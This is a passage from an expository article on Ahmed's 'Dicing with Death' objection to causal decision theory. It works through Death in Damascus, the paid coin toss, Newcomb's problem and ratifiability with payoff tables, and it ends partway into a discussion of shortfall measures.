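# Paying for a coin toss to escape a predictor: causal decision theory and "Dicing with Death"

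## Death in Damascus and the offer of a coin

"Dicing with Death" is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. The philosopher Arif Ahmed published it in the journal *Analysis* in 2014 as a counterexample to causal decision theory (CDT), the view that you should choose the option whose expected effects are best, holding fixed whatever your choice cannot influence. In the thought experiment, Death has predicted which of two cities you will be in and waits for you there. For a small fee, you can decide where to go by tossing a coin whose outcome Death cannot predict. Paying the fee seems clearly sensible, but Ahmed argues that a follower of CDT must refuse, and that CDT is therefore false.

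The main rival to CDT is evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that you should choose the option that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on choosing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT prevails among theorists who distinguish the two, so a clear counterexample to CDT would matter well beyond this puzzle.

### The man who met Death

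Ahmed added the coin to a story from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978), one of the founding papers of CDT. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo. The next day Death knocks at the door of the room where he is hiding. The man protests that he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see the man there because he already knew they would meet in Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) traces the tale to Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* (1933), and before that to versions from the ninth century or earlier, set in other cities.

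Gibbard and Harper then added the rules that turn the story into a decision problem. Death works from an appointment book, which names a city and a time. He made the entry weeks ago, based on highly reliable predictions. You die if and only if the book names the city where you will be. You know all of this, but not which city the book names. Nothing you do tonight can change the entry. But going to a city is strong evidence that the book names it, and much of the argument over the coin is about what a rational person should do with that evidence.

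### Two ways to value an option

In decision theory, your *options* are the things you can choose, which here are staying in Damascus and going to Aleppo. These are pure options, meaning that you don't use a randomizing device. The *states* are the ways the world might be that affect how your choice turns out. Here, either Death is in Damascus or Death is in Aleppo. An option and a state together determine an outcome, and a *utility* is a number for how good you consider that outcome. Survival has a utility of 10 and death has a utility of 0.

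| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Let p be your credence that Death is in Damascus. Since he is in one city or the other, your credence that he is in Aleppo is 1 − p.

Both theories score an option by averaging its utilities over the states, giving more weight to likelier states. They disagree about the weights. In the version of CDT that David Lewis gave in 1981, the causal expected utility of an option A is

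U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K)

For each state K, you multiply your present credence in K by the utility of doing A in that state, and then add up the results. The weight P(K) is the same whichever option you are scoring. EDT puts a conditional probability in its place:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) u(A, K)

Here P(K | A) is your credence in K given that you choose A, so the weights can differ between options. Gibbard and Harper described V as measuring an option's value as news, and U as measuring how well the option promotes your ends. Their own formula for U used the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then K would hold", but this gives the same numbers in Death in Damascus. Riding to Aleppo has no effect on the book, so your credence that the book would list Aleppo if you rode there equals your credence that it lists Aleppo.

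CDT's formula requires the states K to lie outside your influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who does not study because he reasons that the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He wrongly treats the result as settled, when studying would raise his chance of passing. In Death's case, the entry in the book can serve as a state. It would be a mistake to use "Death predicted correctly" and "Death predicted wrongly" instead, weighted by his track record, because your choice settles which of them is true. If the book says Damascus, the prediction is correct if you stay and wrong if you leave.

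With the proper states, CDT gives

U(Damascus) = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − 10p

U(Aleppo) = p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0 = 10p

Aleppo is better when p is above one half, and Damascus is better when p is below one half. At exactly one half, each is worth 5. You need to know p to tell which case applies.

To apply EDT, we need to know only how reliable Death is. Suppose he is right 99 times in 100 about people who stay and about people who leave. Then V(Damascus) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and V(Aleppo) is also 0.1. Staying and leaving are equally bad news, so an evidentialist can choose only by where the last days would be more comfortable, according to *death in damascus*, an article on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research).

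Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, breaks that tie by charging 1 unit for the journey, so that going to Aleppo yields 9 if Death is in Damascus and −1 if he is in Aleppo. V(Aleppo) falls to 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 9 = −0.9, and the evidentialist stays in Damascus, because death is equally likely in either city and staying avoids the charge. The causalist's choice still depends on p, since U(Aleppo) becomes 10p − 1, which beats staying whenever p is above 0.55.

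### Why causalists hold the prediction fixed

Leaving Death's track record out of the weights may seem perverse, but causalists usually defend it with Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. You may take an opaque box alone, or that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. EDT favours taking only the opaque box, because doing so is excellent evidence that it contains the million. The causalist answers that the million is already either there or not, and that in both cases you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. On this view, taking only the opaque box means giving up $1,000 for good news about something you can no longer affect.

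Not everyone accepts this, since people who take one box tend to leave richer. But the causalist can give this answer without any opinion about the prediction, which matters for Damascus. Let x be your credence that the million is in the box. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000x and taking both is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever x is. In *On Dicing with Death*, a defence of CDT against Ahmed, Lu calls this probability a mere place-holder, since a causalist can settle Newcomb's problem without forming a belief about the prediction.

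In Damascus the corresponding difference, U(Aleppo) − U(Damascus), is 20p − 10. It runs from −10 to +10 as p goes from 0 to 1, and it changes sign halfway. Neither city is better in both states, so the causalist has to have a view about where Death is. And that view depends on what you expect yourself to do, because you know how good his predictions are. If d is your credence that you will stay in Damascus, then with Death 99 per cent reliable

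p = 0.99d + 0.01(1 − d)

A few values show the effect.

| Credence that you will stay (d) | Credence that Death is in Damascus (p) | U(Damascus) | U(Aleppo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.794 | 2.06 | 7.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.206 | 7.94 | 2.06 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

Suppose you begin fairly sure that you will stay in Damascus. Death is then probably there too, so Aleppo looks much better, and you start to expect that you will go. But then Death is probably in Aleppo, and you would do better to stay. Armendt stresses that this can happen without any news from outside, since the only new information is what you learn about yourself by deliberating. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, growing confident that you will take both boxes makes you expect an empty box but gives you no reason to take only one.

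A choice is *unstable* when expecting to make it gives you reason to prefer something else. Under CDT, both choices in Damascus are unstable. Calculating once and acting on the result doesn't solve the problem, because even if the calculation is correct for your current credences, acting on it changes them. The Alignment Forum article illustrates this with a bet. Before meeting Death, a traveller puts the chance of leaving for Aleppo at 0.01 per cent. After the warning, the traveller is 99.99 per cent sure that Damascus is the fatal city and expects to survive by fleeing, so a $1 ticket that pays $11 on survival looks like a bargain. After deciding to flee, the traveller can work out that an infallible Death must be in Aleppo, and will sell the ticket back for a cent.

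Philosophers have disagreed about how much this matters. Reed Richter used unstable cases against CDT in the 1980s. Khan reports that Gibbard and Harper thought instability was the right verdict on the man's predicament. Armendt follows the deliberation further and sees no difficulty for CDT in it. The original story makes it hard for critics to show that CDT gives bad advice, because there is no good advice to compare it with. Whichever city you choose, you should expect to die there, and EDT does no better.

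### The merchant's offer

Ahmed's version adds an option that does look good. As Lu retells it, a merchant approaches you after your meeting with Death and offers you the toss of a fair coin for a small fee, Δ. If the coin lands heads, you go to Aleppo, and if it lands tails, you stay in Damascus. Death has foreseen whether you will accept, but the coin is indeterministic, so even he cannot foresee how it will land.

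Randomizing was already a familiar response to the story. Armendt notes that William Harper had discussed it in 1986, and that Paul Weirich had described a Death who notices when people randomize and comes to find them wherever they are. Ahmed's Death does not do this, so the coin works. Ahmed also put a price on the coin. A causalist might use a free coin to choose between two cities that look equally good, but would have no reason to pay for one just to settle the tie.

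The coin certainly seems to improve your prospects. Without it you meet Death 99 times in 100, but with it you meet him only half the time, since the coin is as likely to send you away from him as towards him. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) value a life at $1,000 and price the coin at $1, and they find it hard to believe that even trenchant defenders of CDT would turn it down. A fee of 1 on a scale where survival is worth 10 is proportionally a hundred times higher, but it still seems worth paying for that improvement.

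A causalist counts the benefit differently, because Death is already in one of the two cities and the coin will not move him. It can only send you to one city or the other, and you could go to either for free. Ahmed argues that, whatever your credence about where Death is, at least one city has a higher causal expected utility than the coin, however small the fee. If he is right, either CDT is false or it is a mistake to buy a coin toss that nearly halves your risk of death.

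## Setting up the offer and calculating what the coin is worth

Ahmed uses a few lines of arithmetic to support his claim that one of the cities is always a better choice than the coin. But the result depends on what Death can foresee, when he makes his prediction, and what happens to people who randomize, so the terms of the merchant's offer need to be exact.

### The terms of the offer

Soares and Levinstein specify Death's abilities in a version they call "Random Coin". Death can predict whether you will buy the coin, but he does no better than chance at predicting how it lands. If you don't buy it, he predicts perfectly where you will end up, though they add that little changes if he is only nearly perfect. Let r be his reliability, the probability that he is right about someone who chooses a city without the coin.

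Death must be unable to predict the coin toss. If he could, he would wait in the city the coin was going to pick. He would then meet people who paid for the toss as often as he meets everyone else, so you would get nothing for your fee.

The value of a fair coin doesn't depend on whether Death can foresee who will buy it. The coin sends you to each city half the time, so your chance of survival is one half wherever he waits. This holds even if he cannot tell who will buy the coin and waits in the city he thinks you would choose without it. His foresight does affect q, your credence that Death is in Damascus given that you buy the coin. Lu sets q at one half, reasoning that a Death who expects a toss can do no better than pick a city at random. But the rules also allow him to wait in Damascus for every buyer, and he would do just as well.

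Death must be right much more than half the time about people who choose a city themselves. If r were one half, he would only be guessing, and choosing either city would give the same chance of survival as tossing the coin, without the fee.

Death must also have settled on a city before you choose. *Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019), a general study of when it is rational to randomize, assumes that your choice has no causal influence on the states, because randomizing can be trivially beneficial when it does. Its example is rock-paper-scissors against someone who learns your strategy before choosing a move. Death would be such an opponent if he watched you decide and only then set off. Riding to Aleppo would cause him to go there with probability r, so its causal expected utility would be 10(1 − r), or 0.1 when r is 0.99. The coin would still be worth 5 − Δ, and a causalist would buy it for the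 same reason as everyone else.

Tossing the coin carries no penalty apart from the fee. Paul Weirich imagined rules under which Death hunts down anyone who randomizes. Under those rules the coin is worth −Δ, since you pay and then die. If Death instead pursues a buyer with probability s, the coin is worth 5(1 − s) − Δ. With r at 0.99 and a fee of 1, EDT still prefers the coin to either city, which it values at 0.1, as long as s is below 0.78. Armendt regards rules that forbid or penalize randomizing as an outside restriction on your options, so Ahmed's case is cleaner without them.

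Finally, the merchant must be the only source of unpredictability. Soares and Levinstein assume that Death can foresee the result of any coin you toss in your head. They call such a coin "pseudo-random" because you can find no pattern in how it lands, but Death knows the result. Otherwise you could randomize for free and would not need the merchant. A blog post with the same title as Ahmed's paper, *Dicing with death*, points out that Ahmed makes a similar assumption about the tie-break, which is whatever settles the choice when several options still look equally good after deliberation. Some defenders of CDT reject the assumption, and Lu sees no principled reason why a person could not act as their own chance device.

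### The payoff table and the proof

Once there is a coin, the outcome can depend on how it lands as well as on where Death is. Ahmed therefore divides the possibilities into four states. Lu reproduces his table:

| | Heads, and Death is in Aleppo | Tails, and Death is in Aleppo | Heads, and Death is in Damascus | Tails, and Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
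| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the coin | −Δ | 10 − Δ | 10 − Δ | −Δ |

If you buy the coin, you go to Aleppo on heads and stay in Damascus on tails, so you die in the first and last columns and survive in the middle two. You pay the fee in every column. If you think money doesn't matter to the dead, you can change the payoff for dying from −Δ to 0. The coin is then worth 5 − Δ/2 instead of 5 − Δ, which makes no difference to the argument.

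One might object to the columns because a coin that nobody tosses lands neither heads nor tails. Lu replies that the merchant can toss it whether or not you buy. Lu also shows that splitting each state in two by some further fact doesn't change an option's value if the fact makes no difference to how that option turns out. In Newcomb's problem, for example, you could split each state by whether the opaque box is red, and taking both boxes would be worth the same as before.

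You can also avoid the objection by keeping the original two states and putting the coin's chances into the payoffs, as Soares and Levinstein do. Whether Death is in Damascus or Aleppo, buying the coin gives you a 50% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of 10, minus the fee, so the coin's entry is 5 − Δ in both columns.

To apply CDT to the four-state table, you need a credence for each column. Since the coin is fair and its outcome has no connection with Death's location, you should divide p equally between heads and tails, and do the same with 1 − p. The two Damascus columns get p/2 each and the two Aleppo columns get (1 − p)/2 each. Multiplying and adding along the rows gives the cities the same values as before, along with a value for the coin:

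U(Aleppo) = 10p

U(Damascus) = 10(1 − p)

U(coin) = ½ × (10 − Δ) + ½ × (−Δ) = 5 − Δ

In the last line, the two columns in which a buyer survives have a combined credence of (1 − p)/2 + p/2, which is one half for any p. So the value of the coin does not depend on where you think Death is.

The values of the two cities always add up to 10, so at least one city is worth 5 or more. The coin is worth less than 5 if the merchant charges anything, so at least one city is worth more than the coin. Ahmed's proof, as Lu presents it, reaches the same result by supposing that the coin is worth more than Damascus. Then 10(1 − p) < 5 − Δ, so 10p > 5 + Δ. Since 10p is the value of going to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth more than the coin by over twice the fee. By the same reasoning, if the coin is worth more than Aleppo, it is worth less than Damascus.

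With a fee of 1, the values look like this:

| Credence that Death is in Damascus (p) | U(Damascus) | U(Aleppo) | U(coin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

If p is below 0.4 or above 0.6, the coin ranks second, ahead of going to the city where you expect Death to be. If p is between 0.4 and 0.6, the coin ranks last. It is always worth less than going to the better city, and the gap is smallest when p is 0.5, where it equals the fee.

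This is a weaker result than the causalist has in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better than taking one whatever the predictor has done. Neither city is better than the coin in both of the original states, because a city is worth 0 if Death is there, while the coin is worth 4 in either state. For every value of p, at least one city beats the coin, but which city does so depends on p. A causalist can therefore be sure that the coin is not the best option even before knowing which city is better.

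### Why changing the coin does not help

The result does not depend on the particular numbers in Ahmed's table. Suppose that the coin has chance h of landing heads. For each state K, the average payoff of tossing it is h times the payoff of going to Aleppo in K, plus 1 − h times the payoff of staying in Damascus in K, less the fee. When you weight these averages by your credences in the states and add them up, you get

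U(coin) = h × U(Aleppo) + (1 − h) × U(Damascus) − Δ

The first two terms are a weighted average of the two cities' values. A weighted average can't be higher than the larger value, so a free coin is worth at most as much as the better city, and a coin with a fee is always worth less.

Icard presents this as the standard argument against randomizing in Bayesian decision theory, which represents uncertainty by probabilities and ranks options by expected utility. The argument requires the states to be causally independent of your choice, but it allows your choice to be evidence about them. Icard gives the example of an opponent at rock-paper-scissors who cannot see your strategy but is very good at predicting it. If you find yourself inclined towards rock, you have reason to think that your opponent has anticipated rock. Death is such an opponent. As long as you weight the states by your present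 credences, as CDT does, Death's skill at predicting can change the values of the two cities, but it cannot raise the coin's value above that of both cities.

Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, reaches the same conclusion with a traveller who is choosing between a fast itinerary with a tight connection and a slower, safer one. The traveller has a drawer full of coins with different biases. If one itinerary is better, the traveller should book it, because any coin would mix it with a worse one. If the itineraries are equally good, every coin is acceptable, but so is booking either itinerary without a coin. Zollman adds that choosing a coin means choosing to know less about what you are going to do, and that in classical decision theory you never have a reason to do that. An evidentialist who meets Death does have a reason, because Death can't foresee anything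 about her route that she can't foresee herself.

Zollman requires the toss to be uncorrelated with the states. A coin that put the traveller on the fast itinerary only when there was going to be no delay would be well worth having, but it would be "effectively magical". Likewise, in the Damascus case, if the merchant's coin had a 0.7 chance of picking the city where Death was not, it would be worth 7 − Δ, or 6 with a fee of 1. At that fee, a causalist who was evenly divided about where Death was would buy any coin with more than a 0.6 chance of avoiding him. So CDT allows paying for a coin that carries information about where Death is, but Ahmed's coin carries none.

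A biased coin without this information is no improvement. Let p be 0.7, so that Aleppo is worth 7 and Damascus is worth 3. A fair coin costing 1 is worth 4. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 − 1 = 5.6, which is better than the fair coin, but only because it sends you more often to Aleppo, where you could have gone for free. Even a coin certain to land heads would be worth just 6, because you would be paying 1 to go to Aleppo.

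An evidentialist may also have no reason to buy the coin if it is biased. If Death foresees that you will buy a coin that picks Aleppo nine times in ten, he can wait in Aleppo. You then survive one time in ten, and at a fee of 1 the purchase is worth nothing. With a fair coin, you survive half the time wherever he waits.

Nor does it help to make one city more attractive. Armendt describes versions of the original story with an incentive against travelling. Let b be a bonus for being in Damascus, which you receive whether you live or die. The values become

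U(Damascus) = 10(1 − p) + b

U(Aleppo) = 10p

U(coin) = 5 + b/2 − Δ

Tossing the coin gets you half the bonus on average, because it sends you to Damascus half the time. The values of the two cities now add up to 10 + b, so the better city is always worth at least 5 + b/2, and the coin is worth less than the better city by at least the fee. With a bonus of 1 and a fee of 1, each city is worth 5.5 when p is 0.55, and the coin is worth 4.5.

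### What an evidentialist would pay

If you choose either city yourself, Death is there with probability r, so under EDT

V(Damascus) = V(Aleppo) = 10(1 − r)

If you buy the coin, the relevant credence is q. You survive if the coin lands heads while Death is in Damascus, or if it lands tails while he is in Aleppo, so

V(coin) = 10 × (½q + ½(1 − q)) − Δ = 5 − Δ

The two theories therefore agree about what the coin is worth but disagree about what the cities are worth. For an evidentialist, each city is worth 10(1 − r), which is close to 0 when Death is reliable. For a causalist, at least one city is worth 5 or more, however reliable Death is.

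An evidentialist buys the coin when 5 − Δ is greater than 10(1 − r), or in other words when

Δ < 10r − 5

At r = 0.9, each city is worth 1 and the fee must be below 4. The limit rises with Death's reliability:

| Death's reliability (r) | Value of each city under EDT | Fee must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

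A causalist won't pay anything at any of these reliabilities. At a fee of 1, the theories recommend different choices whenever r is above 0.6, so they can differ even when Death is far from a perfect predictor.

The table also shows that an evidentialist would accept a fee of 4.8 when r is 0.99, although this is nearly half the value of surviving. The blog post *Dicing with death* uses this to question the intuition in favour of buying. However, Ahmed can keep the fee tiny because his proof works for any fee above zero.

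The limit on the coin's price is lower when the two cities differ. Armendt suggests that Death might be better at predicting people who go to one city than the other. Suppose Death is right 99 times in 100 about people who stay in Damascus but only 80 times in 100 about people who leave for Aleppo. Riding to Aleppo is then worth 2 under EDT, so tossing the coin is better only if it costs less than 3. If Death is equally reliable about both cities but being in Damascus carries a bonus of b, the limit falls to 10r − 5 − b/2, because someone who stays gets the whole bonus and someone who tosses gets half of it on average.

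Soares and Levinstein's figures for "Random Coin" fit these formulas. They work in dollars, with survival worth 1,000 and a fee of 1, and calculate that the coin's causal expected utility is 499, while at least one city is always worth 500 or more. Dividing by 100 gives 4.99 and 5. If your credence that Death is in Damascus is 0.9, going to Aleppo is worth 900, staying is worth 100 and the coin is still worth 499. Because their Death is a perfect predictor, an evidentialist values each city at 0 and would pay up to $500 for the coin. The causalist refuses the coin because one of the cities is always worth at least $1 more, while the evidentialist values it at $499 more than either city.

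### From the calculation to the case against CDT

The calculation alone doesn't refute CDT, since a causalist could accept every line of it and conclude that nobody should buy the coin. Lu sets out the full argument in three premises:

1. CDT does not recommend buying the coin.
2. Buying the coin is the uniquely rational choice.
3. A decision theory that fails to recommend the uniquely rational choice in this case cannot be correct.

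Therefore, CDT is not correct.

Lu accepts that CDT does not recommend the coin and calls Ahmed's mathematics correct, but disputes the other two premises. Ahmed's argument needs buying the coin to be uniquely rational, because if it were one of several reasonable choices, a theory could recommend something else without being wrong. EDT makes the purchase uniquely best when the fee is below 10r − 5, but Ahmed can't rely on EDT in an argument against its main rival. He needs people to find the purchase clearly right before they have chosen between the two theories, and whether they should is a separate dispute.

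The premise about what CDT recommends is also limited. The proof shows that buying the coin never has the highest causal expected utility, but not which city a causalist should choose instead. As in the original story, that depends on p, which can change as you deliberate. Some causalists therefore hold that you should keep revising your credences and choose only when further calculation gives you no reason to change them. Here, this process seems to end with you evenly divided between the two cities and certain that you won't toss the coin.

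According to the blog post *Dicing with death*, Ahmed mentions this equilibrium reply in a footnote but presents it as an alternative to CDT. The post calls that misleading because it thinks a causalist has to take the course of deliberation into account. If the equilibrium view is a rival theory, Ahmed can set it aside and still claim to have refuted CDT, but if it is the proper way to apply CDT, he has to refute a version of CDT that includes it.

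In either case, the arithmetic covers the simplest equilibrium view, because it holds for every value of p, including one half, where this deliberation settles. At that point, each city is worth 5 and the coin is worth 5 − Δ, so someone who waits for equilibrium and then maximizes causal expected utility still refuses the merchant's offer. To recommend the coin, a version of CDT would have to add a further test for options or calculate their values differently. Soares and Levinstein offer "Random Coin" as a counterexample to the versions of CDT developed by the philosophers James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, both of whom build on a theory of how credences change during deliberation, but they do not rule out that another version would recommend buying.

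## Checking whether buying the coin is ratifiable

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* is a classic statement of EDT, proposed a further test for options. In the 1983 edition, he advised choosing what would be best for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen" (quoted in Halpern's *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, 2018). He called an option that meets this standard *ratifiable*. According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), Newcomb's problem had convinced Jeffrey that his own formula sometimes favours the wrong option, and he hoped the new requirement would prevent these mistakes.

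Jeffrey left the idea informal. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, made it exact by building it into CDT. Suppose that you choose option A, and work out how likely each state K would then be. Use those probabilities to calculate the causal expected utility of every option B, including A itself:

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) u(B, K)

An option A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. Harper's formula also averages over hypotheses about objective chances, but it reduces to this one when Death has already made his choice.

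You use the probabilities that EDT would use for A, but apply them to all the options, as a causalist would. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, suppose you take one box. Then the opaque box contains the million, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. If you suppose you take both boxes, the opaque box is empty, so taking one box is worth $0 and taking both is worth $1,000. Taking both is better on either supposition, so it is the only ratifiable option.

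Skyrms points out that U(A | A) equals V(A), the value EDT gives to A. An evidentialist compares V(A) with V(B), evaluating each option on the supposition that you choose it. Jeffrey's test evaluates both options on the supposition that you have chosen A.

### A coin with a fee and a coin without one

Suppose that Death predicts perfectly, the fee is 1, and q is one half, so that buying the coin leaves you evenly divided about where he is. Each row of this table starts from a different supposition about what you choose:

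| Supposed choice | U(Damascus) | U(Aleppo) | U(coin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Buy the coin | 5 | 5 | 4 |

An option is ratifiable if no other number in its row is higher than its own. None of the three options meets this condition. If you suppose that you stay in Damascus, Death is there, and you would survive by going to Aleppo. The reverse holds if you suppose that you go to Aleppo. If you suppose that you buy the coin, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so you would have the same chance of survival if you went straight to either one and kept your money.

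This does not depend on perfect prediction. With r at 0.99, the first row becomes 0.1, 9.9 and 4. Choosing a city fails the test whenever r is above one half. Buying the coin fails for every fee above zero and every value of q, because Ahmed's proof covers any credence about where Death is, including the one you would have after buying.

The blog post *Dicing with death* tries to make this result intuitive by raising the price, so that the merchant wants your arms. If you are fairly confident that you will pay, you have no reason to think Death is waiting in Aleppo in particular. Riding there directly would give you a fair chance of surviving with your arms intact, so paying no longer looks like a good idea. The post concedes that deciding on either city would be even worse.

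If the merchant charges nothing, the last row becomes 5, 5 and 5. Taking the coin is then ratifiable, because ratifiability requires only that no alternative be better. Neither city is ratifiable even then, since supposing that you stay in Damascus makes Aleppo worth 10, and vice versa. If the merchant charges any fee, no option is ratifiable.

Harper had already analysed the version with a free coin in 1986, treating the story as a game against Death in which you lose 100 if you meet him and nothing if you escape. He assumed that Death can predict whether you will randomize but not the result. Choosing between the two cities with equal probability then gives you an expected loss of 50, whatever Death does. Harper argued that the ratifiability requirement is not defective just because you may need to randomize to satisfy it, since in game theory, too, the only stable strategies in many games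 are mixed ones.

Fees for randomizing cause the same trouble in game theory. Halpern describes a version of rock-paper-scissors, from earlier work with Rafael Pass, in which players pay a small charge for randomizing. Without the charge, the game has an equilibrium in which both players choose each move a third of the time. With the charge, a player who randomizes could always do better by picking a best reply and saving the money. But if neither player randomizes, one of them has a reason to switch. So the game has no equilibrium, however small the charge.

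### Why a free coin may still fail

Accepting the free coin is ratifiable only if q is exactly one half. Suppose q is 0.7, so that Death waits in Damascus for most buyers. Given that you accept the coin, Damascus is worth 3, Aleppo is worth 7 and the coin is worth 5. You would do better to ride to Aleppo, and once again no option is ratifiable. This change makes no difference to an evidentialist.

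Halpern proves that a ratifiable act always exists if randomizing costs nothing and carries no evidence of its own. The second condition means that your credences, given that you choose a mixture, must be the corresponding mixture of your credences given each pure option. A perfectly reliable Death is certain to be in Damascus if you stay there and certain not to be if you leave. An even mix of 1 and 0 is one half, so the second condition gives q its required value.

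Halpern calls that condition reasonable but not trivial, and gives an example in which it fails. A predictor puts $1,000 in a red box if she expects you to choose the blue one, and in the blue box if she expects you to choose the red one. Randomizing evenly between the boxes would be ratifiable under the two conditions. But if she puts the money in the red box whenever she expects you to randomize, then randomizing is strong evidence that the money is there. You would do better to take the red box, so no option is ratifiable. Likewise, no option would be ratifiable if Death waited in Damascus for everyone who bought the coin.

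The difficulty can arise even if the predictor does not react to randomizing. Joyce (2009) shows this in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* with a case by Andy Egan. You are deciding whether to shoot a king. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. You may have a brain lesion that gives many people the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake, so that they miss. Your credence that you have the lesion is now 0.3, but it would rise to 0.75 if you chose to shoot and fall to 0.125 if you chose to refrain.

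If you suppose that you shoot, shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.75 = −5, so refraining, which is worth 0, would be better. If you suppose that you refrain, shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.125 = 7.5, so shooting would be better. You might also have a device that shoots with some chance between 0 and 1. If using it is no evidence about the lesion, your credence that you have the lesion stays at 0.3 when you suppose that you use it. Shooting is then worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4, and the device is worth something between 0 and 4. No setting of the device is ratifiable, even though it is free, because shooting would always be better.

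The same reasoning applies in Damascus if buying the coin tells you nothing new about Death, so that q equals p, your present credence that he is there. Taking a free coin would then be ratifiable if p were 0.5, but not if it were 0.7. Joyce says that a mixed option leaves the probabilities of the states unchanged unless you make special assumptions. Lu makes such an assumption in setting q at one half.

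Joyce adds that people can often go back on a decision to randomize. That matters more when q is not one half. You have no reason to disobey the coin if q is one half, but if q is 0.7 and the coin tells you to stay, you would still have reason to ride to Aleppo.

### Harper's rule and its silence

*Ratificationism* is the view that you should choose only ratifiable options. In Harper's version, you choose whichever ratifiable option has the highest causal expected utility by your present credences. He excludes unratifiable options because committing yourself to one gives you evidence that the commitment is irrational. He admits that the proposal is radical, because it can overrule the ordinary calculation. If p is 0.9 and q is one half, Aleppo is worth 9 and a free coin is worth 5, but Harper's rule still selects the coin because it is the only ratifiable option.

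Ratificationism therefore endorses a free coin when q is one half, but not a paid one. When no option is ratifiable, Harper calls the case "genuinely pathological" and is content for CDT to make no recommendation. Halpern finds this too dismissive, because randomizing takes mental effort, so a charge for it isn't strange. Harper could reply that you don't need the merchant's coin, because he also thinks an undecided person can serve as their own chance device.

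A fee can also leave Harper's rule with a bad recommendation. He discusses an example of Skyrms's in which you may take the money under one of three shells, and a very good predictor has arranged the money as follows:

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Take shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Take shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

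Among the pure options, only shell 1 is ratifiable, so following the rule means taking ten cents even though shell 2 or shell 3 would almost certainly bring at least $10. Harper answers that you can randomize. If you take shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, and the prediction follows the same odds, each of these shells is worth $73.33 and the mixture is ratifiable. But if the mixture costs even one cent, shell 1 is again the only ratifiable option.

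The rule gives no advice in Ahmed's case, and philosophers disagree about what a theory should imply when this happens. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, lists several possibilities: every option might be forbidden, decision theory might give no verdict, or it might be indeterminate which options are permitted. *Tournament Decision Theory*, which proposes an alternative to both CDT and EDT, considers two forms of ratificationism. When none of the three options is ratifiable, the strict form forbids them all and the permissive form allows them all.

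Joyce distinguishes two principles about regret. The strong principle prohibits any choice that you know you will regret. The weak principle prohibits such a choice only if you have an alternative that you would not regret. With a free coin and q at one half, even the weak principle rules out both cities. With a paid coin, you will regret whatever you choose, so the strong principle rules out every option and the weak principle rules out none. Joyce rejects the strong principle, arguing that regret is no objection to a choice when you would regret every choice.

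None of these responses helps a causalist who wants to meet Ahmed's challenge by recommending that you buy the coin. Giving no advice may be better than giving bad advice, but it still satisfies the first premise of his argument, which is only that CDT does not recommend buying the coin. The permissive view allows you to buy it, but equally allows you to go straight to a city.

### Choosing the option that falls short by least

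Schwarz also mentions adding a backup rule for cases where nothing is ratifiable. Skyrms suggests that someone who sees that no option is ratifiable may as well maximize causal expected utility by their current credences. In the Damascus case, that means going to one of the cities, since the coin never has the highest value.

You could also rank the options by how good each looks once you have decided on it. Each city then scores 0 and the coin scores 4. *Dicing with death* uses a measure of this kind to conclude that deciding to randomize is the least bad option. But the score is U(A | A), which equals V(A), so a causalist who adopts this backup rule ranks the options exactly as an evidentialist would.

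A more causalist repair is to ask how badly each option fails the test. Define an option's shortfall as the gap between its value and the value of the best option, on the supposition that you choose it:

shortfall(A) = max U(B | A) − U(A | A)

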